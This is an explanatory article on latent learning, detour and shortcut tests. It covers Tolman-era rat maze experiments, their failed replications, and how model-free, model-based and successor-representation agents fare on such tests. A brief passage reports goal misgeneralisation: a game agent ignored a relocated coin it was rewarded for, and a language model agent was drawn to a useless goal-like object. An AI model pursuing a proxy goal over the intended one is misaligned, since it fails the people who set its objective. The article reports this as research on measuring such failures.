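# Latent learning, detour and shortcut tasks as tests of goal-directed control in artificial agents

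## What do latent learning, detour and shortcut tests measure?

Latent learning, detour and shortcut tests measure what an animal or an artificial agent has learned about its surroundings. Psychologists devised them for rats in mazes in the first half of the twentieth century, and they are most closely associated with the American psychologist Edward Tolman. Researchers now run the same designs on reinforcement learning agents (programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward), models of animal navigation, and language models. The experimenter lets the agent learn its way around, changes one thing about the place, and watches where the agent goes next. Its choice is evidence about whether it had learned the layout or only which movements had led to reward.

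An example maze has nine rooms. From the start room, a left-hand passage leads through three rooms to the food, which takes four moves. A right-hand passage leads through four other rooms to the same food, which takes five. Two agents have trained in the maze for a long time, and both always turn left. The map agent has stored which rooms connect and works out its route from that. The habit agent has stored only which move to make in each room along the route, because those moves led to food before. Both agents behave the same way on the trained route, so an observer cannot tell them apart by watching them follow it.

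In a detour test, a barrier blocks a known path to the goal, and the agent must choose another way. Here, the experimenter closes the passage between the last left-hand room and the food, places each agent in front of the barrier, lets it try the move and fail, and returns it to the start. The map agent then turns right, while the habit agent turns left again and walks up to the barrier. The habit agent repeats its old choice because the failed move did not change what it had stored about the start room.

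A shortcut test leaves the old route open and adds a door from the second right-hand room straight into the food room. The right-hand route then takes three moves, while the old left-hand route still takes four. An agent passes if it takes the new, shorter path without any training on it. Once the map agent has seen the door from close by, it turns right at the start. The habit agent still goes left and reaches the food, so an experimenter who counted only successful runs would miss its failure.

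Latent learning is learning that happens without reward and shows only when a later goal makes it useful. To test for it, the experimenter first lets both agents wander through the maze without food (the pre-exposure phase). The experimenter then puts each agent in the food room, which now contains food, and returns it to the start. The map agent takes the shorter way on its first attempt. The habit agent has no rewarded movement to repeat, so it can only guess. It will guess right about half the time in this maze, so a single correct turn is weak evidence, and a serious test needs many runs or more junctions.

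### States, rewards and values

Terms from reinforcement learning make the contrast exact. A state is the agent's situation, here the room it occupies, and an action is a move it can make from there. After each action the environment returns a reward, a single number such as 1 for stepping into the food room and 0 for any other move. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. Two functions describe the maze. $P(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ gives the reward for taking that action in that state.

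Value is the total future reward an agent expects from a state or action, with later reward counted for less. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, rebuilt Tolman's tasks as grid mazes for simulated agents. They define the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ as

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}R_{t+k}\;\middle|\;S_t=s\right]$$

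Here $R_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps from now, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over possible outcomes under the policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards more than earlier ones. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, turning left in the nine-room maze is worth $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, because three unrewarded moves come before the rewarded one. Turning right is worth $0.9^4$, or about 0.66.

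There are two main ways for an agent to arrive at such numbers. Model-free learning takes them directly from reward, without storing which state follows which. In its standard form, temporal difference learning, the agent compares what it expected with what it got after each move from $s$ to $s'$, and shifts its stored estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference:

$$\delta = R(s,a)+\gamma V(s')-V(s), \qquad V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\,\delta$$

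On the first successful run, only the last room before the food gains any value. On the next run, a little of that value passes to the room before it, and after enough runs it has spread back to the start. *Cognitive maps and schizophrenia* (Nour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a kind of look-up table. An action read from such a table is a cached response. The agent reuses an action, or an estimate of its value, that was fixed by past reward, without working out what the action will lead to.

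Model-based planning means using a stored model of which state follows which to work out the best action. The agent learns $P$ and $R$ themselves, and when it faces a choice, it chains single steps together until they reach a reward. Nour and colleagues liken the stored model to Tolman's cognitive map, which is knowledge of how places or states connect that the agent can use for goals and routes it never practised. The connected states can be stages of a computer task as well as rooms.

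With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the two agents weigh the turns at the start room like this:

| Situation | Habit agent's stored worth, left / right | Map agent's computed worth, left / right | First turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained route, nothing changed | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.73 / 0.66 | Both go left |
| Latent learning: food appears after unrewarded exploration | 0 / 0 | 0.73 / 0.66 | Habit agent guesses, map agent goes left |
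| Detour: barrier at the end of the left-hand passage | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.53 / 0.66 | Habit agent goes left, map agent goes right |
| Shortcut: new door from the second right-hand room | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.73 / 0.81 | Habit agent goes left, map agent goes right |

(A left turn is worth 0.53 if the agent then has to come back and go round by the right, making seven moves in total.) The habit agent's numbers don't change because its update rule changes only the estimate for the state the agent has just left. Failing at the barrier lowers the estimate only for the last left-hand room.

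### One change, one scored choice

In each test, the agent learns, and then the experimenter changes one thing. The score comes from the first trial after the change, called the probe trial, before the agent can learn from the new outcome.

How the agent learns about the change matters a good deal. In the simulations by Russek and colleagues, the agent learned about a new reward by repeatedly starting at its location and collecting it, never by travelling there. For the detour, they placed the agent beside the barrier, where it tried the blocked move and learned that the states beyond were out of reach. They then tested which way its values would send it from the start. If the agent had walked the whole route after the change, temporal difference learning would have updated the values of earlier rooms one by one, and a habit agent would soon have chosen correctly too. Its average score over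 a hundred trials might then look quite good despite its early errors.

Russek and colleagues treat the difference between planners and model-free learners as categorical, not as a matter of learning speed, because a planner that has experienced a change where it happened can choose correctly from a distant starting point without further training. A model-free learner generally has to travel from that starting point to the place of the change first.

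Latent learning tests change the reward function $R$ by putting food in one of the rooms while the connections between rooms stay the same. Detour and shortcut tests leave the food where it was and change the transition function $P$, so that some state stops leading to its old neighbour or begins leading to a new one. An agent may cope with one sort of change and not the other, so passing a latent learning test is weak evidence that it will pass a detour test. For example, the successor representation, a stored table of how often the agent expects to visit each state later under its usual behaviour, can adjust to a new reward but in its original form cannot adjust to a new barrier. Replay, the reuse of stored or simulated experience between real steps, makes results harder to interpret because it can update what the agent has stored about distant states without the agent moving.

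Some shortcut tests also demand more than the nine-room maze, in which the agent saw where the new door led. A public-radio essay from WVAS (2013) describes an experiment by Tolman in which rats found their familiar path blocked and had to choose among several other numbered paths. A rat that had learned only which movements were rewarded would probably pick the path most like the old one, number 9 or 10. A rat with a map of the place would pick something like path 6, which pointed towards the food. A rat that knew only which places adjoin could not work out which path to take if that knowledge did not include the new paths. It would also need some record of direction. "Knowing the layout" therefore covers at least two kinds of knowledge, connections and geometry, and a shortcut test may require either.

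### Knowing what an action does and wanting the result

Researchers often hope to use these tests to support the stronger conclusion that the agent acts for the sake of a goal. Goal-directed control means choosing an action because the agent expects it to lead to an outcome it currently wants. A review of psychiatric research, *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, separates knowledge of what an action causes from the value of what it causes. Control can fail if either is faulty or if the two are not combined.

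*Hierarchical Action Control* uses the same pair as a working criterion, counting an action as goal-directed if it responds both to changes in its causal relation to its consequences and to changes in their value. The review also cautions that showing an action to be a habit is less straightforward than theories of habit suggest. This applies to mazes too, since an agent that walks into the barrier may be repeating a cached response, or it may have a map but have failed to register that the passage was shut.

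The maze tests mainly measure whether an agent knows how to reach a goal. In detour and shortcut tests, the food is as desirable after the change as before, and only the route to it changes. Latent learning is less clear-cut. Russek and colleagues class it with tests of changed value, because a room that was worth nothing now holds a reward. But the experimenter supplies the desire by putting food in front of a hungry animal, or a reward in front of a program, so the test mainly shows whether the agent had already learned the way there.

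To test the other half, experimenters leave the layout unchanged and make the outcome less desirable. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets, and injected some of them with a drug that causes nausea, until those rats stopped eating the pellets. When the lever came back, no longer delivering pellets, the injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start of the session. They had never felt sick after pressing the lever, so they seem to have combined their knowledge that it produced pellets with their new aversion to them. The next year, Adams found this effect in rats with 100 rewarded presses but almost none in rats with 500, which suggests that the same action can be goal-directed early in training and cached later.

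For a reinforcement learning agent, the nearest thing to a current desire is the reward it now assigns to an outcome. A network need not store that value separately, so it is hard to tell from a good training score whether the agent pursues the goal or repeats steps that used to lead there. In training, those steps nearly always lead to the goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was usually at the end of the level. When it was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but the intended goal does not. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests for this on "distinguishing levels", where the intended goal and a stand-in for it call for different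 behaviour. It also checks that the agent scores well by the stand-in goal, to rule out incompetence as the explanation.

A detour test alone could have missed the coin agent's fault, because such an agent might find a good route around a barrier but end up in the wrong place. Language model agents can show a similar mismatch between competence and aim. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the agent fetched a key, unlocked a door and reached the goal in every run of a maze that required these steps, but a goal-like object with no use in the task still influenced its behaviour.

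## What did the animal experiments find, and which findings held up?

Many experiments have shown that rats learn a good deal about a maze without being fed there. The evidence that they take new shortcuts is weaker. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 47 experiments based on Tolman's best-known shortcut test and found that subjects preferred the shortcut in only 17% of them.

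### Learning a maze without food

Hugh Blodgett, a psychologist at Berkeley, published the first of these experiments in 1929. He ran three groups of hungry rats through a six-unit maze, one trial a day, and counted an error whenever a rat entered a blind alley. The control group found food at the end from the first day, another group from day three, and the last group from day seven. Until then, the rats in the last two groups ate only in their home cages, about two hours after the run. Their errors hardly fell while the maze was empty, but dropped steeply within a day or so after they first found food there. They could not have learned so many turns from a single meal, so they must have learned many of the blind alleys earlier.

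Tolman and Charles Honzik used a longer maze of 14 T-shaped units in 1930. One group always found food, one never did, and one found it from day 11 onwards. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* shows that the rats that first found food on day 11 did as well on day 12 as those that had found it every day. Day 12 was the probe trial because on day 11 the rats reached the food only after making all their choices.

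The groups without food also improved a little before any food came. Either they were learning and had some small reason to reach the end, or something other than food was rewarding them.

### Could something else have rewarded the rats?

Tolman's main opponents held that a maze only strengthens connections between stimuli and responses. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* recalls their favourite comparison, a telephone switchboard that couples incoming signals to outgoing movements. The leading theorist was Clark Hull, whose calculations, as *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes, used quantities such as habit strength, drive and incentive. In a simplified form of his later theory, the tendency $E$ to make a response is

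$$E = H \times D \times K$$

where $H$ is the strength of the habit, $D$ is drive (such as hunger), and $K$ is the incentive, which grows with the reward on offer.

Under this formula, errors can drop suddenly even if the rat has no map. Suppose that at one junction the correct turn has a habit strength of 0.5 and the turn into the blind alley has 0.4. With $D$ at 1 and an incentive of 0.1, the two tendencies are 0.05 and 0.04, a gap too small to show through ordinary variation in behaviour. Food raises the incentive to 1 and the tendencies to 0.5 and 0.4, so the rat chooses correctly more often, although its habits have not changed.

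Under this theory, something must still have built the stronger habit. Critics pointed out that reaching the end of the maze could have rewarded even the unfed rats, because the experimenter then lifted them out and took them back to their cages. Escaping a frightening place could be rewarding too. The rats may also have grown used to the apparatus, and calmer rats may make fewer errors once there is food to look for. Blodgett's two-hour delay made the meal in the home cage a weak reward for any particular turn, but it did not control for fear or removal from the maze.

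Kenneth Spence, himself a stimulus-response theorist, and Ronald Lippitt controlled better for the reward of being removed from the maze. They used a Y-shaped maze with food in the left arm and water in the right. Rats that had already eaten and drunk made equal numbers of runs to each side, and after every run the experimenters moved the rat to a cage with other rats. They then made some rats hungry and others thirsty. On the next trial, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats did the opposite. Removal had rewarded both turns equally, so it could not explain the difference. Stimulus-response theorists could still attribute the difference to small anticipatory movements, such as chewing or licking, that each arm had come to trigger.

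Spence and Lippitt later found a limit to latent learning. They trained thirsty rats with water on one side and food on the other, then made the rats hungry. The rats kept going to the water side. A strong need may reduce how much an animal learns about things it does not want at the time.

Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and found that the usual account omits much of this dispute. Many of the books state that the experiments proved beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement, or that a cognitive map is the only possible explanation. The finding that unrewarded exploration improves later performance is much better supported than either claim.

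### What happened before the reward matters

The benefit of exploring a maze depends on how each exploration trial ends. In 1946 H. W. Karn and J. M. Porter compared several kinds of pre-exposure in the Dashiell maze. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes the experiment but attributes it to Karn and Munn. One group explored for five days, and each trial ended when the rat reached the empty place where food would later be. Another group explored for as long, but the experimenters took those rats out from any part of the maze. Two more groups got used to confinement without exploring, and the last group had food from the start.

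The rats whose trials had ended at the future food site learned fastest, followed by the free explorers and then the rats that had not explored. Habituation cannot be the whole explanation, since two of the slower groups had also had time to settle down. The free explorers' advantage is also hard to attribute to being removed from the maze, because no single place reliably led to removal. The fastest group may have outperformed the free explorers because they had learned the route to the food site better, or because being taken out there had worked as a reward.

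Robert Sutherland and Robert Linggard ran a similar comparison in 1982 with the Morris water maze, a pool in which rats look for a platform hidden just below the surface. Before the test, they repeatedly exposed one group to the platform where it would later be and another to a platform in the wrong place. A third, naive group was pre-exposed in a pool in a different room. In the test, the rats that had been shown the correct place found the platform much faster than the others. Those shown the wrong place were slower than the naive group at first, but became faster than it once they had found the new location.

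Reaching a platform is a relief to a swimming rat, so this pre-exposure included a reward, but relief alone would not explain why the platform's position mattered so much. The slow start of the wrong-platform group also shows a weakness of probe trials. These rats had learned something useful about the pool, but they first had to discover that the platform had moved, so an experimenter who scored only the first trial would have concluded that pre-exposure did harm.

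Doors in a maze can also hide latent learning. Blodgett and Tolman used doors that stopped rats from retracing their steps. C. T. Daub tested the effect of such doors in 1933, and Menezes and colleagues summarise the results. In a learning phase without doors, rats that had explored the maze beforehand did better than rats that had not, but with doors the two groups did almost equally well. The doors made the maze so much easier that prior knowledge of it gave little further advantage.

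Menezes and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wei Guo and others on mice that repeatedly explored an environment without reward and slept in between. Some cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for spatial memory, stayed only weakly tuned to particular places but gradually became active together with other cells. Guo and colleagues propose that these cells link separate places into a map. That would explain how latent learning works, but it would not show whether an animal will use the map to find a new route.

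### The blocked path

Tolman and Honzik also ran the classic detour test in 1930. Three elevated paths of different lengths led from the start to one food box. The short and middle paths joined before the food, while the long path reached it separately. In training, the rats came to prefer the short path and learned to take the middle path when the short one was blocked before the join.

For the test, the experimenters put the block after the point where the short and middle paths joined, so it closed both. The rats ran into it and went back to the starting junction. Most then took the long path, although a rat with only a ranking of habits should have tried the middle path next, as it had in training. They behaved as if they knew that the middle path led to the same closed stretch.

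This was good evidence, because the rats had to go against a preference that training had built up, but it was not conclusive. Elevated paths have no walls, so the rats may have been able to see the block from the junction. In 1991 F. Ciancia published a re-examination that pointed out serious faults in the experiment's method. The rats had also walked all three paths before, so at most the test showed that they could recombine known routes.

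According to Duvelle and Grieves, animals that meet an obstacle in other settings mostly stay close to it until they find a familiar path or can head straight for the goal. Researchers have since studied detours in more detail using the Tartarus maze, an arena they repeatedly rearrange, and experiments in which mice run around an obstacle to reach a shelter.

### The sunburst maze

The shortcut experiment with numbered paths that the WVAS essay recounts was a 1946 study by Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish. They trained 56 female rats to cross a round table, enter an alley, and follow several right-angled turns to food. A small lamp behind the food was the only light in the room. After just five full runs, the experimenters blocked the alley and added 18 new paths radiating from the table.

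Three rats made no choice within the six minutes allowed. Of the other 53, 19 (36%) ran to the end of path 6, the one towards the food. By chance, four or five would have done so. Only 9.5% took path 9 or 10, the two beside the old alley. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1992), in a reprint of their 1946 paper, define expecting food at a place by this kind of choice. Under the stated conditions, a rat expects food there if it runs down the path. This definition tied claims about expectations to behaviour, and it made the conclusion depend on excluding every other reason for taking path 6.

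The scoring makes Tolman and colleagues' shortcut result hard to interpret. Duvelle and Grieves report that every rat went up the blocked alley first, then walked round the edge of the table and tried more than one path before choosing. The average choice took about three and a half minutes. The six leftmost paths were shorter because the room was too small, and Tolman and colleagues left them out of the results. A rat that chose one of these got a second choice, which they counted together with other rats' first choices. Nine rats were counted on path 1, at the outer edge, and four of those were second choices.

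George Gentry, William Brown and Solomon Kaplan repeated the experiment in 1947 with the same maze and procedure, except that all 18 paths were full length. None of their rats took path 6. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, collects the results of this and later versions:

| Experiment | Took the path towards the food | Took a path beside the blocked one |
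|---|---|---|
| Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish, 1946 (rats) | 36% | 9.5% |
| Gentry, Brown and Kaplan, 1947 (rats) | 0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with nine more training runs | 0% | 30% |
| Gentry, Brown and Lee, 1948 (rats, different maze) | 5% | 52.5% |
| Wilson and Wilson, 2018 (people, no lamp at the goal) | 5% | 35% |

The shorter left-hand paths do not explain the difference, because Herbert Birch and Sam Korn copied them in 1958 and still could not reproduce the shortcut. They counted every entry into a path as well as each rat's final choice. The rats made more than half of all entries into paths 8 to 11, near the old alley, and no more than 18% into paths 5 to 7.

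The 1948 experiment is especially informative because Gentry and colleagues could measure how well the rats knew the maze. They trained 80 rats in a maze with eight choice points until they averaged 0.35 errors per run. In the test, just over half the rats took the paths next to the blocked one, even though those paths led away from the food. So the rats knew the trained route almost perfectly but still did not take a new path toward the food.

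Across all 47 experiments, Duvelle and Grieves found a preference for a path next to the trained one in 32% and no clear preference in 26%. No single factor they examined explained Tolman's result, including the rats' breed, sex and earlier training, and scent trails. The failed replications are much less well known than the original. Tolman's 1948 article on cognitive maps has over 4,000 citations, while six of the twelve published replication studies have fewer than ten each.

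### Simpler ways to take a shortcut

Even an animal that takes the shortcut may not have used a map. In 1996 the biologist Andrew Bennett argued that researchers should stop using the term "cognitive map", because no experiment had ruled out simpler explanations. The animal might have travelled the supposedly new path before, recognised a familiar landmark from a different angle, or kept track of its own movements.

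A rat in the sunburst maze could have chosen the shortcut by walking towards the lamp, without knowing where anything was. Tolman and colleagues replied that a rat doing this should also have favoured paths 5 and 7, on either side of the shortcut, but few rats took those. Later experimenters tested the lamp explanation by moving the lamp. Gentry, Brown and Kaplan put it at the end of path 14, and their rats still preferred the paths near the old alley. But after 20 extra training runs, Birch and Korn's rats did respond to a lamp on the opposite side, and all their final choices were on that side of the alley.

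People more clearly depend on the lamp. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, rebuilt the maze in virtual reality. With the lamp at the goal, 20% of participants took path 6, compared with 5% when uniform background lighting replaced it. In a follow-up, participants pointed towards the goal from the middle of the maze. Duvelle and Grieves note that all the groups could do this, and that the group that took the most shortcuts did it no better than the others. Some people evidently knew where the goal was but took another path.

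Keeping track of movement works differently. Write each leg of the trained route as a vector $\mathbf{d}_i$, with a length and a direction. The straight line from the table to the food is then their sum:

$$\mathbf{g}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{d}_i$$

An animal that stores only $\mathbf{g}$ can pick the right new path from the table without any record of which places adjoin, but it could not use $\mathbf{g}$ to plan a route around a wall. Small errors in each leg add up, so a group of such animals should spread their choices around path 6, but Tolman's rats took the neighbouring paths less often than expected by chance. This result is hard to reconcile with either this explanation or a map with an ordinary amount of error. An unreported cue in the room, such as the smell or sound of the rats' home cages, might have produced the narrow preference, but nobody can check this now.

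*Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice* (2024) gives more support to shortcuts. Jiayun Xu, Leonard Maler and colleagues hid food in one of a hundred holes in an open arena. Once the mice had learned two food sites, they went directly from one to the other, which the researchers took as evidence of a map. However, the mice could have subtracted one stored vector from the other, and whether that counts as a map depends on how strictly one defines the term. The mice could also move in any direction, so they did not have to judge where an unfamiliar corridor led.

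### Why a rat might ignore a shortcut

Long training can change how an animal navigates. In 1996 Mark Packard and James McGaugh trained rats to find food in one arm of a cross-shaped maze, always from the same start. They tested the rats by starting them from the opposite side. After a week of training, most rats went to the place where food had been. After another week, most repeated the turn they had practised, which took them to the wrong arm. When the researchers numbed the caudate nucleus, a brain region involved in habits, these well-trained rats went to the right place again, so the habit had overridden their knowledge of the place without erasing it.

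Overtraining cannot explain all the failures to replicate the sunburst result, because two of the failed replications used Tolman's own brief training schedule. But because of overtraining, a well-trained animal's failure on a test is weak evidence that it has no map.

A shortcut test requires a new path, but a rat that suddenly finds 18 unfamiliar paths may explore or freeze instead of looking for food. In one of Birch and Korn's experiments, 53% of the rats never made a final choice. Roddy Grieves and Paul Dudchenko reported in 2013 that rats failed to take a novel shortcut but could take one they had experienced before. Duvelle and Grieves find the same pattern in the wider animal literature, where animals rarely take a new shortcut without some earlier experience of the path.

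### What a test of an artificial agent should copy

In the best of these designs, an agent that repeats its old movements out of habit, rather than using a map, will visibly take the wrong route. In a detour test, the agent's second-favourite route should share the blocked stretch with its favourite, as in Tolman and Honzik's maze. In a shortcut test, the path most like the trained one should lead away from the goal, as in Gentry, Brown and Lee's experiment.

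In a latent learning test, the experimenter can choose the goal after pre-exposure from several places the agent visited equally often, much as Spence and Lippitt did with food and water. Exploration episodes should not always end at the future goal, since the ending could teach the agent something about that place. A comparison agent should get the same amount of experience in a different maze, like the rats that Sutherland and Linggard put in a different pool.

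An untrained agent is worth testing too, because a bias built into the maze can otherwise look like learning. Gentry and colleagues found that untrained rats tended to choose the paths beside the alley, and that this tendency disappeared when the alley was absent.

The sunburst maze experiments mostly show mistakes to avoid. If a distinctive cue marks the goal, experimenters should move the cue in some of the tests. They should decide beforehand what counts as a choice, and count first and second attempts separately. It also helps if the agent has already seen doors open and close elsewhere, so that only the path is new. Testing copies of the agent at several points in training would show whether a failure was there from the start or appeared only after long practice, as it did in Packard and McGaugh's rats.

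## Which learning algorithms pass which test, and why?

An agent passes one of these tests if, by the probe trial, what it learned where the change occurred has affected its choice at the starting point. Planners pass all three tests and model-free learners fail them, as in the nine-room maze. Agents that use the successor representation do better than model-free learners but worse than planners, though with enough replay they can do as well as planners.

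We can check these claims by hand in a small maze. Seven rooms form a ring, S–A–B–G–E–D–C–S. The agent starts in S and gets a reward of 1 on entering G, where the run ends. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the three-move route via A has a discounted return of $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and the four-move route via C has a return of $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

### Cached values and planning

Q-learning is the standard form of temporal difference learning for actions. It stores a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it applies the rule

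$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Using the maximum assumes that the agent will next take the action with the highest stored value. After long training in the ring, the agent's stored values at S are 0.81 for the move to A and 0.729 for the move to C.

The experimenter shuts the passage between B and G, puts the agent in B, and lets it try to move to G and fail. Going via A is now worth only $0.9^5 \approx 0.590$, because even an agent that turns back at A needs six moves to reach G. But each failed move changes only an entry for B, so the entry at S is still 0.81 and the agent goes to A.

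A planner stores the single steps instead. Value iteration, a common planning method, repeatedly sweeps through all the states and applies

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

If all values start at zero, the first sweep gives B and E a value of 1, the second gives A and D 0.9, and the third gives S and C 0.81. With the passage from B to G removed from the model, six sweeps give values of 1 for E, 0.9 for D, 0.81 for C, 0.729 for S, 0.656 for A and 0.590 for B. At S, the planner compares $0.9 \times 0.656 = 0.590$ for A with $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$ for C and goes to C.

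The planner had to correct only one stored fact, that B leads to G. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the general reason why models transfer well. A local change in the world usually requires only a local change in the model, while it can make cached values wrong in many places. But planning can require a lot of computation. The number of operations in one sweep of value iteration is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which becomes impractical in large worlds.

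### The successor representation

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed storing something between a value and a model. The successor representation is a table $M$. Its entry $M(s,s')$ is the number of visits to $s'$ that the agent expects after starting in $s$ and following its policy $\pi$, with later visits counted for less:

$$M^{\pi}(s,s')=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{I}(s_t=s')\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right]$$

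The term $\mathbb{I}(s_t=s')$ is 1 if the agent is in $s'$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. A separate list $w$ holds the reward in each state. To get the value of a state, the agent multiplies its row of the table by this list:

$$V(s)=\sum_{s'}M(s,s')\,w(s'), \qquad\text{or}\qquad V=M\cdot w$$

The agent can learn the table with the same machinery that it uses for values. After a move from $s$ to $s'$, it shifts the whole row for $s$ towards one visit to $s$ plus the discounted row for $s'$:

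$$M(s,:)\leftarrow M(s,:)+\alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_s+\gamma M(s',:)-M(s,:)\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_s$ is a row of zeros with a 1 in the place for $s$. This rule does not use reward, so the agent can fill in the table during pre-exposure.

Suppose the agent wanders through the ring at random, turning either way with equal probability, and each walk ends when it reaches G. Its expected discounted arrivals at G are then:

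| Room | B | A | S | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M(\text{room},G)$ | 0.662 | 0.472 | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.472 | 0.662 |

The experimenter now puts the agent in G with food, and the agent sets $w(G)$ to 1, which immediately turns the numbers in the table into values. From S, the agent compares the values of the two neighbouring rooms, 0.472 for A and 0.386 for C, and goes to A. It has passed the latent learning test without chaining any steps together.

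(These figures discount the move into G as well, so they are 0.9 times what they would be on the scale used earlier. Carvalho and colleagues start counting visits at the next state, which removes the difference. If the walks carried on through G, every entry in the table would be about 2.5 times as large. Neither change affects which turn the agent prefers.)

Russek and colleagues tested latent learning in simulation on a grid of 100 squares. The agent took 25,000 random steps, then was placed 20 times on a square that now held a reward of 10, which it collected. An agent that had learned a successor table by temporal differences immediately had values that led along the shortest path from the starting square to the reward. A comparison agent that learned ordinary state values had learned nothing about the route.

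*Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) notes that an agent that has the table can quickly recompute its values for any reward function. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) describes agents that can therefore replan at once when the goal moves. The table still has to be accurate over long distances. In that work, an agent with a single table of small steps failed to reach goals 25 or more steps away, while one that also learned a coarser table did much better. Deep versions of the successor representation replace the table with a neural network because a table needs an entry for every pair of states, which means 49 entries for the ring and 10,000 for the grid used by Russek and colleagues.

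The successor representation can also fail a latent learning test, because its entries describe how the agent used to move, not the shortest route. If three dead-end rooms opening off A are added to the ring, the two routes to G stay the same length, but an agent wandering at random now spends time in the dead ends. Its expected discounted arrival at G falls to 0.305 when it starts from A and 0.324 when it starts from C, so it later takes the longer route via C, while a planner would still go via A.

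### Why a barrier defeats the stored table

In the plain ring, the experimenter now shuts the passage between B and G and again puts the agent only in B, where it tries the blocked move and stays where it is. Each failure lowers $M(B,G)$ toward zero. The row for A does not change, because the agent updates a row only when it leaves that state. $M(A,G)$ is still 0.472, so at S the agent chooses A and fails the detour test.

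The table contains the total expected visits to G from A, but it doesn't record that those visits depended on the passage from B to G, which is the only thing that changed. In the detour simulation by Russek and colleagues, the agent took 10,000 exploratory steps, made five rewarded runs, and then took 40 single steps from the square next to the new wall. Its values still led it towards the wall. Russek and colleagues varied the learning rates and other settings and found none that let this algorithm pass.

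A test with the barrier right next to the choice point is a weak test of whether an agent can plan. In these simulations, the agent chooses by comparing the values of neighbouring states. If the probe trial started at A instead of S, the agent would compare a value near zero for B with 0.386 for S and correctly turn back. An agent that stores ordinary state values and looks one step ahead would also turn back, once its value for B had fallen far enough.

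The same problem affects a shortcut test in the ring. Suppose a door opens from C to G, and the experimenter puts the agent in C and lets it go through. Going from S via C is now worth 0.9. An agent at S that looks up the value of C will choose correctly, even if its model covers only that one step. A Q-learner will still go to A, because its entry at S for the move to C is still 0.729.

The nine-room maze from the first section is a better test because its new door is two moves from the start. A successor table learned on a random walk gives 0.302 for the first left-hand room and 0.247 for the first right-hand room. Going through the door changes only the row for the second right-hand room, so the agent still turns left.

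### Recomputing the table from single steps

Russek and colleagues also tested an agent that stores single steps and works out the successor table from them before each choice. It first combines the transition function with its record of its own behaviour:

$$T^{\pi}(s,s')=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,P(s'|s,a)$$

$T^{\pi}(s,s')$ is the probability that the agent's next state after $s$ is $s'$. Adding up the probabilities of being in each state after no steps, one step, two steps and so on gives the whole table:

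$$M^{\pi}=I+\gamma T^{\pi}+\gamma^2(T^{\pi})^2+\cdots=(I-\gamma T^{\pi})^{-1}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which counts the agent's presence in its current state.

When the agent finds the passage at B shut, it changes the row for B in $T^{\pi}$ so that B leads only back to A. Recomputing the table changes every other row that depended on that passage. Expected discounted arrival at G falls from 0.472 to 0.134 for A and from 0.386 to 0.260 for C. The agent now goes to C, even though it has never walked from S to the barrier. In the nine-room maze, the new door raises the figures to 0.374 for the left turn and 0.440 for the right, so the agent takes the shortcut.

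This agent passed both the latent learning and the detour test in the simulations. Russek and colleagues programmed in which square lay in each direction, so the agent had to learn only which moves were open. The result therefore shows what the agent could do with correct single-step knowledge, but not how easily it could acquire that knowledge.

### When the old policy is out of date

The recomputed table is still based on the agent's previous behaviour, so the agent can overlook a reward that should change what it does. Suppose a start room leads to a left room and a right room, each with two exits. The left room's exits are worth 0 and 5, and the right room's are worth 0 and 10. After training, the agent goes right from the start room and takes the exit worth 10. Whenever the experimenter starts it in the left room, it takes the exit worth 5.

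The experimenter now raises the reward at the previously worthless left-hand exit to 20 and places the agent there so that it observes the change. Without discounting, the left room is now worth 20 and the right room 10. But the agent predicts from its record of its behaviour that it will take the old exit from the left room, so it values that room at 5 and goes right. A planner using value iteration goes left because it recalculates the maximum value over the exits.

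Russek and colleagues call this kind of test policy revaluation. In their version, the agent made 20 runs to a reward of 10, alternating between two starting places. A reward of 20 then appeared elsewhere, and the agent learned about it only at that spot. From one of the starting places, an agent using either the learned or the recomputed successor representation still went to the smaller reward.

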